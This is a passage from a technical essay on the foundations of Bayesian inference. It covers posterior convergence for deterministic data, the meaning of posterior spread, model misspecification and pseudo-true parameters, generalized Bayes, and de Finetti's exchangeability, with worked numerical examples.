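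On this view, the statement that the posterior "converges to a normal distribution" has a rather odd meaning. Only the posterior's shape converges. The normal distribution has a new centre and width at every $n$, so there need not be a single distribution that the posterior approaches. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* explains the phrase as the density becoming "highly peaked and behaving like a normal kernel" around its estimate.

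The doubling-block sequence shows how little we can infer about the location from the shape. From the second term on, the sequence's share of ones stays between 1/3 and 5/7, so all three conditions hold under the uniform prior. The table gives the posterior at the ends of four successive blocks. The last column shows how far the mean has moved from the row above, in units of that row's standard deviation.

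| Terms | Ones | Posterior | Mean | Standard deviation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 511 | 341 | Beta(342, 171) | 0.667 | 0.021 | |
| 1,023 | 341 | Beta(342, 683) | 0.334 | 0.015 | 16 |
| 2,047 | 1,365 | Beta(1366, 683) | 0.667 | 0.010 | 23 |
| 4,095 | 1,365 | Beta(1366, 2731) | 0.333 | 0.007 | 32 |

Each of these posteriors is very nearly normal. At 1,023 terms the skewness is 0.04, and the product of height and width from the proof is 0.3992, compared with a limit of 0.3989. The statistician would report a 95% probability that $\theta$ lies between about 0.31 and 0.36. After the next 1,024 terms, which are all ones, the 95% range is 0.65 to 0.69.

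More data make this worse. Between the ends of successive blocks, the posterior mean moves by about 1/3 while the posterior standard deviation shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the shift, measured in standard deviations, grows like $\sqrt{n/2}$. The forecasts are also poor. At 1,023 terms, the posterior predictive distribution for the number of ones among the next 1,024 has mean 342 and standard deviation 21, but all 1,024 are ones.

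Chen's theorem holds for this sequence but does not prevent the problem. In a passage quoted by Clarke and Chanda, Chen says that the data sets for different $n$ need not be related to each other and "simply form a well-defined deterministic sequence". So the data set of size 1,024 doesn't have to extend the one of size 1,023. One could use the alternating sequence for odd $n$ and the doubling-block sequence for even $n$, and the posteriors would still become normal. The theorem describes what a posterior looks like when a data set is large, but it doesn't describe learning, because it doesn't connect one data set with the next.

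Clarke and Chanda suggest that one way to stop a posterior from concentrating at a limit point is to keep its variance from going to zero. This isn't always necessary, since the posterior variance for the doubling-block sequence goes to zero and there is still no limit point.

### Theorems that need no data at all

Miller (2019), in *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*, takes the same idea further. A generalized posterior replaces the likelihood with some other function that measures fit, such as one based on the sample median. Its density is proportional to

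$$\exp(-n f_n(\theta))\,\pi(\theta),$$

where $f_1, f_2, \dots$ can be any sequence of functions that meets certain conditions. For an ordinary posterior, $f_n(\theta)$ is the average log loss of model $\theta$ on the first $n$ observations. Miller emphasises that the main theorems involve no probability model and "do not even require that there be data". Their limits are limits of fixed sequences, and probability enters only in the applications.

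Miller reaches a stronger conclusion under the stronger assumptions that the estimates converge to some $\theta_0$ and that the curvature of $f_n$ converges. The posterior then concentrates at $\theta_0$, and its rescaled density approaches a normal density in total variation, meaning that the largest difference between the probabilities the two densities give any set goes to zero. The alternating sequence meets these assumptions. Its $f_n$ tends to $-\tfrac12\ln\theta - \tfrac12\ln(1-\theta)$, which is lowest at 1/2 and has curvature 4 there. The predicted standard deviation is therefore $1/\sqrt{4n}$, or 0.05 at $n = 100$, close to the 0.049 found by direct calculation.

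The doubling-block sequence doesn't qualify, because $f_n$ doesn't converge. At $\theta = 0.25$, the average log loss keeps oscillating between about 0.65 and 1.02 nats. Miller's theorems do apply if one looks only at the ends of the blocks of zeros, which gives $\theta_0 = 1/3$, or only at the ends of the blocks of ones, which gives $\theta_0 = 2/3$.

An unsettled centre doesn't prove that the data lack a distribution, however, because it can also occur when the model is badly wrong about the true one. Miller gives the example of a model that treats the data as normal with unknown mean and known variance when they are independent draws from a Cauchy distribution, which has such heavy tails that it has no mean. The posterior concentrates near the sample average. But the average of $n$ Cauchy draws has the same distribution as a single draw, no matter how large $n$ is, so the posterior keeps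 narrowing around a point that never settles.

There is an obvious objection to drawing comfort from any of these theorems. A result that holds when there are no data can hardly show that a posterior draws sensible conclusions from data. Miller says much the same, warning that one can't expect an arbitrarily defined posterior to quantify uncertainty in a meaningful way. For a check on that, the paper turns to frequentist coverage, meaning how often intervals built from the posterior would contain the target value if the data were random. That check needs a sampling distribution, which the deterministic-input view does without. (Clarke and Chanda say that frequentists have no counterpart to Chen's theorem, but that wouldn't make the theorem a test of accuracy.)

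The deterministic-input view is right in the narrower sense that calculus alone can show a posterior becoming bell-shaped and narrowing as a fixed sequence of data grows. A narrow bell-shaped posterior is therefore no evidence that the model is right or that the data came from a probability law.

### What the spread can measure

The posterior standard deviation of 0.015 can be understood partly through log loss, rather than as uncertainty about a real coin's chance of heads. When a posterior is nearly normal and the prior is flat, a model one standard deviation from the peak has a total log loss about 0.5 nats higher than the best model's, and a model two standard deviations away has one about 2 nats higher. So the 95% range at 1,023 terms is, to a good approximation, the set of coin models whose total loss on those terms is within 2 nats of the best. The model with $\theta = 2/3$ has a loss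 236 nats higher than the best model's at that point. All of this remains true of the first 1,023 terms after the next 1,024 arrive, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a forecast.

This reading is sound but limited. It also shows how much of the posterior's spread the analyst settled before seeing the data. For the coin model with a uniform prior, every string of 1,023 terms gives a posterior standard deviation of at most about 0.0156, so the posterior was certain to be narrow.

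In a normal model with known variance, the observed values do not affect the spread of the posterior. Suppose the model treats observations as normal with unknown mean and standard deviation 1, and the prior is flat. After 100 observations, the posterior is centred at 5 with standard deviation 0.1, whether all the observations equal 5 or half are 0 and half are 10. If the model also estimates the variance, the second data set gives a posterior standard deviation for the mean of about 0.5. So the choice of model determines whether the spread depends on the scatter in the data.

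The Gaussian process, one of the methods that Clarke and Chanda recommend for streams, has the same feature. It is a prior over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. In their formulas, the predicted mean depends on the observed values, but for a given variance parameter the predicted variance does not. Clarke and Chanda estimate the variance parameter from the data, so the overall size of the observations has some effect on the predicted variance. When the next observation has no distribution, they call the predictive distribution "only a statement of our belief for the location".

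For Gaussian processes one can do better than that, at least when the observations have no noise. In the simplest case, the prior is Brownian motion. Suppose a quantity is 0 at time 0, we measure it as $y$ at time 1, and we want its value at time 1/2. The posterior mean is $y/2$, halfway along the straight line between the two known values, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/2.

Now forget about probability. Let $f$ be any fixed function with $f(0) = 0$ whose squared slope averages at most 1 between times 0 and 1. How far can the straight-line estimate be from the truth? The error is

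$$f(\tfrac12) - \tfrac12 f(1) = \tfrac12\left(\int_0^{1/2} f'(t)\,dt - \int_{1/2}^1 f'(t)\,dt\right),$$

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that its size can't exceed 1/2. A tent-shaped function that climbs to 1/2 and comes back down to 0 reaches the limit. The posterior standard deviation is therefore exactly the worst-case error over this class of functions.

Motonobu Kanagawa and colleagues give the general version in a 2018 review of Gaussian processes and kernel methods. Every Gaussian process comes with a way of measuring the size of a function (here, the square root of the average squared slope). With noise-free observations, the posterior standard deviation at a point is the largest error the posterior mean can make there over all functions of size at most one.

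This is the best meaning that anyone has given to posterior spread for fixed inputs, because it is a guarantee about a quantity nobody has measured yet. It comes at a price. The analyst has swapped an assumption about probability for an assumption about how rough the function can be, and the guarantee fails if that assumption is wrong. Suppose the measurement at time 1 is 3. Then the function must have size at least 3, so it lies outside the class, but the posterior standard deviation is still 1/2. If instead the measurement is 1, the only function in the class that fits is the straight line itself, so the worst-case error is really zero, and the standard deviation is again 1/2. In general, for functions of size at most $B$, the worst-case error given the measurement is

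$$\tfrac12\sqrt{B^2 - y^2},$$

which does depend on $y$. The posterior standard deviation is the worst case over everything that one might have measured.

The two readings concern different functions. With probability one, a path drawn from Brownian motion is so jagged that its average squared slope is infinite. Anyone who adopts the worst-case reading therefore has to give up the idea that the prior describes what the function is like.

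### Where the map breaks down

The map from data to posterior isn't always defined. Suppose the only model on the list is strict alternation, and it predicts a million terms perfectly. A single misrecorded digit then makes the divisor in Bayes' rule zero, so there is no posterior. Someone who believes the model can dismiss this as an event of probability zero, but someone who declines to give the data a distribution can't. On the deterministic-input view, the analyst therefore has to make sure that the map is defined for every input that could arrive. For zeros and ones, it is enough to give some prior weight to the coin model with a uniform prior on the coin's bias.

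Clarke and Chanda say that the habit of treating received data as fixed rests on the interpretation of conditional probability. But for continuous data, conditional probability does not determine the posterior on any null set, meaning a set of data values with total probability zero.

Conditional distributions are unique only up to null sets, and a null set can contain every value that anyone records. Suppose $\theta$ has a standard normal prior and a single observation is normal with mean $\theta$ and variance 1. The usual posterior after observing 2.37 is normal with mean 1.185 and variance 1/2. An alternative rule gives the usual posterior unless the observation has finitely many decimal places, in which case it returns the prior. The numbers with finitely many decimal places form a countable set, so they have total probability zero, and the alternative rule is a valid version of the conditional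 distribution. Yet every measurement ever written down in decimals has finitely many places, so a statistician who followed this rule would never update the prior.

Nobody would use such a rule, but conditional probability alone doesn't exclude it. Someone who believes in a true continuous distribution can dismiss the set because the data will almost surely miss it, though this is a strange thing to say about data already recorded. Someone who starts from one fixed data set has to choose a version and defend the choice.

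One defence is to require that the posterior vary continuously with the data. In this example, only the usual version does. Another is to treat the record 2.37 as meaning that the value lies between 2.365 and 2.375. This interval has positive probability under every model, so Bayes' rule gives a single answer, which is almost identical to the usual posterior. This matches how instruments work, though it requires an extra integral for each observation.

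It matters that the posterior is continuous in the data, because recorded numbers are never exact, but continuity isn't guaranteed. Suppose two models have equal prior weight, one uniform on [0, 1] and the other uniform on [0, 2]. If the largest of ten observations is 1.00, the likelihood is $2^{10}$ times higher under the first model, so its posterior weight is 0.999. If the largest observation is 1.01 instead, that weight is zero. Extreme-value distributions can cause similar discontinuities, since the range of values they allow also depends on their parameters.

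In 2010, Andrew Stuart gave conditions that rule out such jumps in inverse problems, where one infers an unknown function from indirect, noisy measurements. Under these conditions, a small change in the data produces at most a proportionally small change in the posterior. Jonas Latz showed in 2020 that much weaker conditions guarantee continuity, though not the proportional bound. Roughly, the likelihood must be positive, vary continuously with the data for each parameter value, and be bounded above by a function of the parameter with a finite average under the prior. The numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule then vary continuously, and the denominator is never zero. The normal model above meets these conditions, but the two uniform models don't, because their likelihoods jump to zero at the edges.

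Even a continuous map can be extremely sensitive when there are many observations. Take two normal models with variance 1, one with mean 0 and one with mean 1, and give them equal prior weight. The log of the posterior odds in favour of the second is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \left(x_i - \tfrac12\right).$$

If 1,000 sensor readings average exactly 0.5, the two models get equal weight. If the sensor reads 0.01 too high throughout, the log odds rise by 10 and the second model gets a weight of 99.995%. The map from data to posterior is continuous at every sample size, but as the stream gets longer, a smaller error in each reading is enough to change the weights this much.

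## The view that an unknown true distribution should still be assumed

The deterministic-input view has no general account of what would make a posterior accurate. Many statisticians provide one by assuming that an unknown distribution produced the data, while accepting that no model they can write down matches it exactly. They can then define the error in a forecast or estimate by comparing it with that distribution.

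Watanabe (2022), in *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source*, builds a theory on this position. The analyst knows that the model and prior are "fictional" candidates. The unknown information source is a distribution $q$ that supplies independent observations, and a second distribution, $Q$, describes how $q$ arose. The aim is to measure how well each candidate forecasts data from $q$, which the analyst never has to write down.

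### Scoring a candidate against an unknown source

Watanabe's main measure is the generalization loss,

$$G_n = -\int q(x)\,\ln p(x \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\,dx,$$

which is the expected log loss of the current posterior predictive distribution on one new observation from $q$. For the string 1101 and the coin model with a uniform prior, the forecast of another 1 is 2/3. If the coin is really fair, the generalization loss is 0.752 nats. If its chance of heads is 0.75, the loss is 0.579. Since nobody knows $q$, nobody can calculate this loss directly.

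Leave-one-out cross-validation, the procedure behind stacking, estimates the generalization loss from the data alone by averaging the scores for the left-out observations. If a 1 is removed from 1101, the remaining three terms include two ones, and the model gives the missing 1 a probability of 3/5. If the 0 is removed, the remaining terms are 111, and the model gives the missing 0 a probability of 1/5. The average log loss over the four terms is 0.785. If the observations are independent draws from $q$, the expected value of this score equals the expected generalization loss for a sample with one observation fewer, whatever $q$ is and however wrong the model. The best argument for the view is probably that one can estimate how badly a wrong model will forecast by assuming only that the observations are independent draws from some distribution.

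Watanabe also uses the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the prior predictive probability of the whole data set. It therefore equals the total log loss. For 1101 it is $\ln 20$, or 2.996, and for the first three terms it is $\ln 12$, or 2.485. The difference of 0.511 is the loss on the fourth term. The expected generalization loss is therefore the expected increase in free energy from one more observation.

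The two measures can still favour different candidates. The free energy includes the earliest forecasts, where the prior matters most, while cross-validation scores only forecasts made from nearly all the data. In one of Watanabe's examples, the data come from a standard normal distribution and the analyst must choose one number in the prior. As the sample grows, the value that minimises the free energy tends to 2, while the one that minimises the cross-validation loss tends to 4.

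Cross-validation also tends to give its lowest loss when the forecasts are worst, a weakness that Watanabe thinks many statisticians don't know about. Suppose a fair coin gives 60 heads in 100 tosses. The rule of succession then gives heads a probability of 0.598, so its generalization loss is 0.713, which is worse than the 0.693 from saying 1/2. But its cross-validation loss is 0.683, which is better than any forecaster of a fair coin can expect. The cross-validation estimate is right on average over many samples, but the analyst has only one. Watanabe proposes combining cross-validation on half the data with a score on the other half, which halves the variance of the estimate for well-behaved models.

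### Where the posterior ends up

If no value of $\theta$ gives the true distribution $q$, then under fairly general conditions the posterior concentrates on the value whose distribution is closest to $q$ in Kullback-Leibler divergence. Statisticians call this value the pseudo-true parameter.

This happens because log losses add up. If one model's expected loss is 0.1 nats per observation higher than another's, then after 100 observations its total loss is about 10 nats higher, and its posterior weight relative to the other has fallen by a factor of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the general form. The posterior density is roughly proportional to

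$$p(\theta)\,e^{-n\,(d(\theta)-d^*)},$$

where $d(\theta)$ is the divergence per observation between the truth and model $\theta$, and $d^*$ is its lowest value in the family.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that several values may be equally close to the truth, with none closer, and that the posterior then need not converge. For example, a fair coin might be modelled with only two options, $\theta = 1/4$ and $\theta = 3/4$, which have equal prior weight and are equally far from the truth. The posterior odds in favour of 3/4 are 3 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails, so 55 heads in 100 tosses give odds of 59,049 to 1. But the lead of heads over tails is a random walk that keeps changing sign, so the posterior probability of each model keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Allowing every value of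 $\theta$ between 0 and 1 solves the problem in this example. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, found that the posterior does converge for exponential families, a large class that includes the full coin model, under mild assumptions.

A model with the wrong shape shows what a pseudo-true parameter captures and what it misses. Imagine a call centre that models the length of its calls with an exponential distribution, $p(x \mid \lambda) = \lambda e^{-\lambda x}$, whose mean is $1/\lambda$. In fact 90% of calls are simple and average 5 minutes, while 10% are difficult and average 55 minutes, with an exponential distribution for each kind. The overall mean is 10 minutes and the standard deviation is 23.5. The expected log loss of the model with rate $\lambda$ is

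$$-\ln\lambda + 10\lambda,$$

which is lowest at $\lambda = 0.1$. The posterior therefore concentrates on a rate of 0.1 per minute, which gives the right mean but gets much else wrong. Under the fitted model, 0.25% of calls last more than an hour; the true figure is 3.4%. The fitted median is 6.9 minutes, and the true one is 4.0.

The difficult calls greatly affect this answer, since without them the pseudo-true rate would be 0.2. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* identifies this sensitivity to rare, extreme observations as a general feature of Kullback-Leibler divergence and recommends other measures of closeness to analysts who care mainly about typical cases.

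### Why the intervals have the wrong width

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior of a smooth but wrong model still becomes approximately normal, with its centre in the right place but often with the wrong width. For a single parameter, let $V$ be the curvature of the expected log loss at the pseudo-true value, and let $J$ be the variance of the slope of the log loss on one random observation. After $n$ observations, the posterior variance is about $1/(nV)$. But the best-fitting value would vary from one sample to the next with a variance of about

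$$\frac{J}{nV^2}.$$

If the model is right, $J$ equals $V$ and the two variances agree, so a 95% posterior interval is also roughly a 95% confidence interval. If the model is wrong, there is no reason for the variances to agree.

For the call centre, the slope of the log loss is $x - 1/\lambda$, so $J$ is the variance of the call lengths, 550. The curvature is $1/\lambda^2$, so $V$ is 100. After 400 calls the posterior standard deviation is 0.005, but the best-fitting rate has a sampling standard deviation of 0.0117. A 95% posterior interval would therefore contain the pseudo-true rate in only about 60% of samples. The interval can also be too wide. If every call had four exponential stages averaging 2.5 minutes each, the mean would still be 10 minutes but the standard deviation would be 5, and the nominal 95% interval would contain the pseudo-true rate in 99.99% of samples.

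Kleijn and van der Vaart's example is a normal model with a fixed variance of 1, the same model that gave a posterior standard deviation of 0.1 after 100 observations, however scattered they were. If each observation is a random draw with equal chances of being 0 or 10, the 95% interval contains the true mean only about 24% of the time. Changing the true variance can bring this coverage arbitrarily close to 0 or 1.

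The sandwich correction replaces the posterior variance with an estimate of $J/(nV^2)$. (With several parameters, $J$ and $V$ are matrices and the formula becomes $V^{-1}JV^{-1}/n$.) For the calls, the analyst needs only the sample mean and standard deviation. Another remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $w$, known as the learning rate. Here $w = 0.18$ gives the right width, which is equivalent to counting the 400 calls as 73. In *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) reviews these methods and explains that a single power can't in general correct the widths for several parameters at once. Some newer methods reshape the whole posterior to match the sandwich variance.

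*Non-parametric Bayesian inference via loss functions under model misspecification* (Luo, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) avoids the parametric likelihood. In the simplest version of its approach, the Bayesian bootstrap, the analyst gives the 400 calls random weights that sum to one, finds the rate with the lowest weighted loss, and repeats this many times. The spread of the resulting rates reflects the scatter in the calls, so in a typical sample their standard deviation is close to 0.0117.

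Correcting the interval's width doesn't make the pseudo-true parameter any more useful. An accurate interval around 0.1 doesn't help a manager who needs to plan for hour-long calls. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2024) make a similar criticism of economic practice in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*. They consider a policymaker who knows the distribution of the data exactly, but whose model may be wrong about how that distribution relates to the quantity of interest, such as the average effect of a treatment. Within the class of priors they study, beliefs about that quantity concentrate on the pseudo-true value only if the prior treats the model's errors as negligible. Small changes to such a prior can stop beliefs from concentrating there.

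### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

An analyst who wants the median call length could aim at it directly. *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, by Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, connects a parameter to the data through any suitable loss function $\ell(\theta, x)$, such as $|\theta - x|$ for the median. The result is a generalized posterior of the kind that Miller studied:

$$\pi(\theta \mid x) \propto e^{-w\,\ell(\theta,x)}\,\pi(\theta).$$

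If the loss is log loss and $w = 1$, this is Bayes' rule.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker derive the formula by treating the choice of a posterior as a decision. They score every possible distribution over $\theta$ by its expected loss on the data plus a penalty for moving away from the prior, and choose the one with the lowest total. They also require the update to give the same answer however the data are split, as Bayes' rule does. The penalty must then be a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives the formula. The derivation does not require $x$ to be random. They even apply it to an expert's remark that "θ is close to 0", for which nobody has a probability model, by using a loss proportional to $\theta^2$.

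A true distribution returns as soon as one asks what $\theta$ is. For ordinary data, they define it as the value that minimises

$$\int \ell(\theta,x)\,dF_0(x),$$

where $F_0$ is the unknown distribution of the observations. The prior expresses belief about where this minimum lies, so without $F_0$ there is nothing for the belief to be about. Newer theory mostly keeps a target of this kind. For example, *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) describes the ordinary Bayesian target as the values that minimise the divergence between the data generating process and the model.

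Choosing $w$ also often requires assuming a true distribution. Doubling $w$ narrows the posterior without changing its target, and for a general loss no probability model fixes the scale. Jewson reports that most methods choose $w$ to match how the estimate would vary under repeated sampling, which presupposes a distribution to sample from.

McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, argue that many of these posteriors aren't beliefs. They distinguish a belief posterior, which follows from a joint probability model for the data and the parameter, from a decision posterior, which is a set of weights that someone chooses because they do well under a loss and a penalty. They prove that a loss-based update can produce a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. One can test this by checking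 that the integral of $e^{-w\ell(\theta,x)}$ over $x$ is finite and the same for every $\theta$.

For the loss $|\theta - x|$ on the whole real line, the integral is $2/w$ for every $\theta$, so a likelihood exists. Tukey's loss, which robust statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers, levels off for distant observations, so its integral is infinite and it corresponds to no probability model.

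### Checking a model against its own simulations

Gelman and Shalizi also start from the premise that every model is false. They write that in social science, an analyst with enough data could reject any model now in use. They therefore treat a prior as a part of the model that makes estimates more stable, rather than as a sincere belief that one of the models is true. An analyst can test the prior against the data along with the rest of the model.

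Their main tool is the posterior predictive check. The analyst draws a parameter value from the posterior, simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. The analyst then compares some feature of the real data with the same feature in the simulations.

For the first 100 terms of the alternating sequence, the coin model's posterior is Beta(51, 51). Strings simulated from the fitted model switch between 0 and 1 about 49 times, give or take 5. The real string switches 99 times, which has a probability of about $10^{-30}$ under the model. A check on the number of ones would miss the fault, since the real string has 50 ones and the simulations centre on the same number, so the analyst has to choose a feature that could reveal it.

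Gelman and Shalizi used such comparisons in a study of income and voting in American states. Their first model gave each state its own level of support for the Republicans but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. They plotted the survey data against the fitted curves and saw that this assumption was wrong. When they let the effect vary by state, they found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much larger in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

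These checks don't depend on an unknown $q$. The $10^{-30}$ is a probability under the fitted model, so someone who takes the deterministic-input view can use it too. But a model that passes will forecast well only if later data resemble the data used in the check, and the check gives no reason to expect that.

### Is it contradictory to use a model and deny a source?

Watanabe argues that anyone who uses a model is already committed to an unknown distribution. If an analyst's model treats the observations as independent given $\theta$, then the prior and model together make the data exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable. By de Finetti's theorem, the data are then independent draws from some unknown $q$, which itself follows some distribution $Q$. The analyst's prior and model are a special case of this description. Watanabe concludes that accepting the special case while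 rejecting the general one is "a mathematical contradiction".

The argument works against someone who believes the coin model, because data from that model come from some distribution. But an analyst who treats the model as a tool never asserts that the data came from it, and the model is described as fictional in Watanabe's own framework. The analyst can use the rule of succession to make forecasts, and judge it by its log loss, without believing the model.

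McAlinn and Takanashi's distinction supports this reply. They point out that a total loss can be the same for every ordering of the data without the data being exchangeable, because there may be no joint probability model behind the loss. The coin model is a harder case because its loss is a log-likelihood and can be interpreted in terms of beliefs. But the analyst can do the same arithmetic without adopting that interpretation.

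Later in the same paper, Watanabe allows that a sample may not come from a random variable in the real world, and that $q$ may exist only in the analyst's mathematical reasoning. The theorems still hold, because they cover every $q$. Someone who denies that the data have a true distribution can accept this reading, but it weakens the guarantee. Cross-validation then estimates the expected loss under an imagined $q$, which may tell us little about the next real observation.

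The appeal to exchangeability is harder to defend, because order matters in many data streams. An analyst who models each day's share price as depending on the previous day's hasn't assumed exchangeability, so the argument doesn't apply. When an analyst does assume exchangeability, the assumption may be badly wrong. Under every exchangeable distribution, the share of ones converges with probability one, so the doubling-block sequence, whose share of ones doesn't converge, has probability zero.

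After 1,023 terms of that sequence, the coin model's cross-validation loss is 0.64 nats. Its loss on the next term is 1.10, and would be the same on each of the next 1,024 terms if the forecast stayed fixed. Updating the forecast after every term brings the average loss over that block back to 0.64, but the generalization loss is defined for the forecast made at the start. The sandwich correction for independent data doesn't help either. For zeros and ones, the estimates of $J$ and $V$ always agree, so the correction leaves the posterior standard deviation at 0.015. Watanabe acknowledges that methods for evaluating time series models are "not yet fully constructed", and mentions leave-future-out cross-validation, which scores forecasts made only from earlier data.

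Dropping exchangeability could repair the argument, but the conclusion would then be trivial. Any Bayesian model implies a joint distribution for the data, so believing the model means believing in some joint distribution. But any data will fit some joint distribution, as the point-mass objection showed.

Gelman and Shalizi's formula for the posterior doesn't require independent data, but it does require the divergence per observation to approach a limit. If the true distribution is a point mass on one sequence of zeros and ones, this divergence is the model's average log loss on that sequence. The average converges for the alternating sequence, which gives a pseudo-true value of 1/2, but not for the doubling-block sequence, which therefore has a true distribution but no pseudo-true parameter. So defenders of this view have to assume that the source is stable in some way, which is a much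 stronger assumption than that a source exists.

Watanabe's web page *Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Uncertainty* makes the argument more bluntly. It cites a theorem by Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian decision theory, to claim that anyone who makes decisions automatically believes in some probability distribution. But Savage's theorem applies only to people whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions, and the probabilities it yields describe those people's own beliefs. Someone can have such beliefs about a data stream without thinking that a true distribution produced it.

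## The view that probability expresses only beliefs about observations

The probabilities in Savage's theorem describe the decision-maker's beliefs. De Finetti thought probabilities never describe anything else. On this view, analysts have no unknown probability distribution to discover. They can only state the rates at which they would bet on things that people can later observe, and check that these rates are consistent with one another.

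### Betting rates

De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, uses a contest that one can win, draw or lose. Suppose someone sets betting rates of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30 for the three results and will take either side of any bet at those rates. An opponent can then buy three bets, each paying 100 liras on a different result, for 90 liras in total, and is certain to collect 100. If the rates are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the opponent sells all three bets for 110 liras and pays out 100. Only rates that add up to one prevent a sure loss. Rates that rule out such losses are coherent, and de Finetti derives the addition rule for probabilities from this requirement.

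Coherence leaves the choice of rates open, as de Finetti intended. He compares it to formal logic. Someone who believes that Socrates is a tree and that trees are snakes should conclude that Socrates is a snake, but logic doesn't determine whether to believe the premises. Similarly, people can base their rates on symmetries, past frequencies or anything else they find persuasive.

The paper also argues against defining probability as a limiting frequency. No finite number of trials can affect the limit, so the limit may have nothing to do with the trials anyone cares about. For example, if infant mortality in a country falls steadily towards zero, the limiting frequency of infant deaths is zero, but no insurer could base its prices on that while mortality is still high.

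### How a judgement of symmetry produces a parameter

De Finetti derived $\theta$ in the coin model from exchangeability, without assuming that coins have a true chance of heads. Someone who judges four tosses exchangeable gives 1101 and 0111 the same probability. Fortini and Petrone explain in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) that such a person would not normally treat the tosses as independent, because they would then learn nothing about any toss from the others and would never change their forecasts.

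Suppose this person also thinks that every number of ones in the four tosses, from zero to four, is equally probable. Three ones then have probability 1/5 and can come in four orders, so 1101 has probability 1/20. The uniform prior gave the same figure, but this calculation doesn't use a chance of heads. The same judgement about five tosses gives 11011 a probability of 1/30. Dividing 1/30 by 1/20 gives 2/3 as the probability that the next toss after 1101 is a one, which matches the rule of succession.

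De Finetti's representation theorem, which he set out at length in *La prévision* (1937), covers every exchangeable set of beliefs about an infinite sequence of zeros and ones. For any such beliefs there is exactly one distribution $\pi$ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that each string with $k$ ones in $n$ terms has probability

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 \theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\pi(\theta).$$

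The believer must also assign probability one to the share of ones converging. The parameter stands for the limit, which is the long-run share of ones, and the prior $\pi$ is the believer's distribution for it.

A long finite sequence shows why. Imagine 1,000 exchangeable tosses, and suppose for the moment that 600 of them are ones. Every arrangement is equally probable, so the first four tosses are like four balls drawn without replacement from an urn of 600 white and 400 black balls. The string 1101 has probability

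$$\frac{600 \times 599 \times 598 \times 400}{1000 \times 999 \times 998 \times 997} \approx 0.0865,$$

while a coin with $\theta = 0.6$ gives it 0.0864. The person doesn't know that there will be 600 ones, so they average over the possible totals. As the sequence gets longer, drawing without replacement becomes indistinguishable from tossing a coin, and the average becomes the integral.

The theorem describes a person's beliefs, not the source of the data. Fortini and Petrone illustrate this with an urn of unknown composition. Someone who judges the draws exchangeable assigns them the same probabilities as if a random process had first chosen the composition from a prior, even though the composition is fixed and no such process took place. They warn that the usual shorthand, in which observations are independent draws from $F$ and $F$ comes from a prior, can misleadingly suggest that a true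 $F$ exists. Watanabe argues that using an exchangeable model commits a person to an unknown distribution, but this argument depends on reading the shorthand literally.

Exchangeability is only a judgement. In the 1974 preface quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, de Finetti writes that a symmetry matters to probability "in someone's opinion", if it leads that person to assign equal probabilities. Another person could judge that strings are equally probable only if they start with the same digit and have the same number of each kind of transition. Under an extra condition, that judgement leads to a mixture of Markov chains, in which the chance of a one depends on the previous term. After 100 terms of the alternating sequence, a person with this belief and uniform priors gives a probability of 50/51, or about 0.98, that the next term is zero, while someone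 who judges the terms exchangeable gives 0.5.

The theorem conflicts somewhat with de Finetti's insistence on observable things, because it assumes an infinite sequence, which nobody observes. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* notes that the result fails for finite sequences. If someone draws both balls from an urn with one white and one black, the strings 10 and 01 are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But any mixture of coins that can produce 10 can also produce 11, which these draws cannot. For long sequences the error is tiny, as in the comparison of 0.0865 with 0.0864, so a follower of de Finetti can treat the infinite sequence as a convenience.

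### Starting from the forecasts

If the prior and the parameter only summarise beliefs about observations, one can try to do without them and state the forecasts directly. A rule that gives a probability for the next observation after every possible past also determines the probability of every string, which is the product of the successive forecasts. Fortini and Petrone report two conditions under which these string probabilities are exchangeable. The forecast must not depend on the order of the past observations, and the next two observations must be equally probable in either order. The rule of succession meets both conditions. For example, after 1101 it gives "one, then zero" and "zero, then one" the same probability, 4/21.

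Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, turn such a rule into a posterior. They argue that uncertainty about a quantity comes from missing observations, since anyone with all the data could calculate it. So the analyst simulates the missing data, calculates the quantity from the real and simulated data, and repeats this many times.

Suppose the data are 1101 and an analyst using Laplace's rule wants the share of ones in a population of six. The fifth term is a one with probability 2/3. If the simulation produces a one, the analyst treats it as real and updates, so the sixth term is a one with probability 5/7. If it produces a zero, that probability is 4/7. The total number of ones is therefore five with probability 10/21, four with probability 8/21 and three with probability 3/21. If the population is infinite, the analyst simulates thousands of terms in each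 run and records the share of ones at the end. The distribution of the recorded shares approaches Beta(4, 2), the ordinary posterior. Doob had already proved that this distribution and the posterior agree in general when the forecasts come from a prior and a likelihood.

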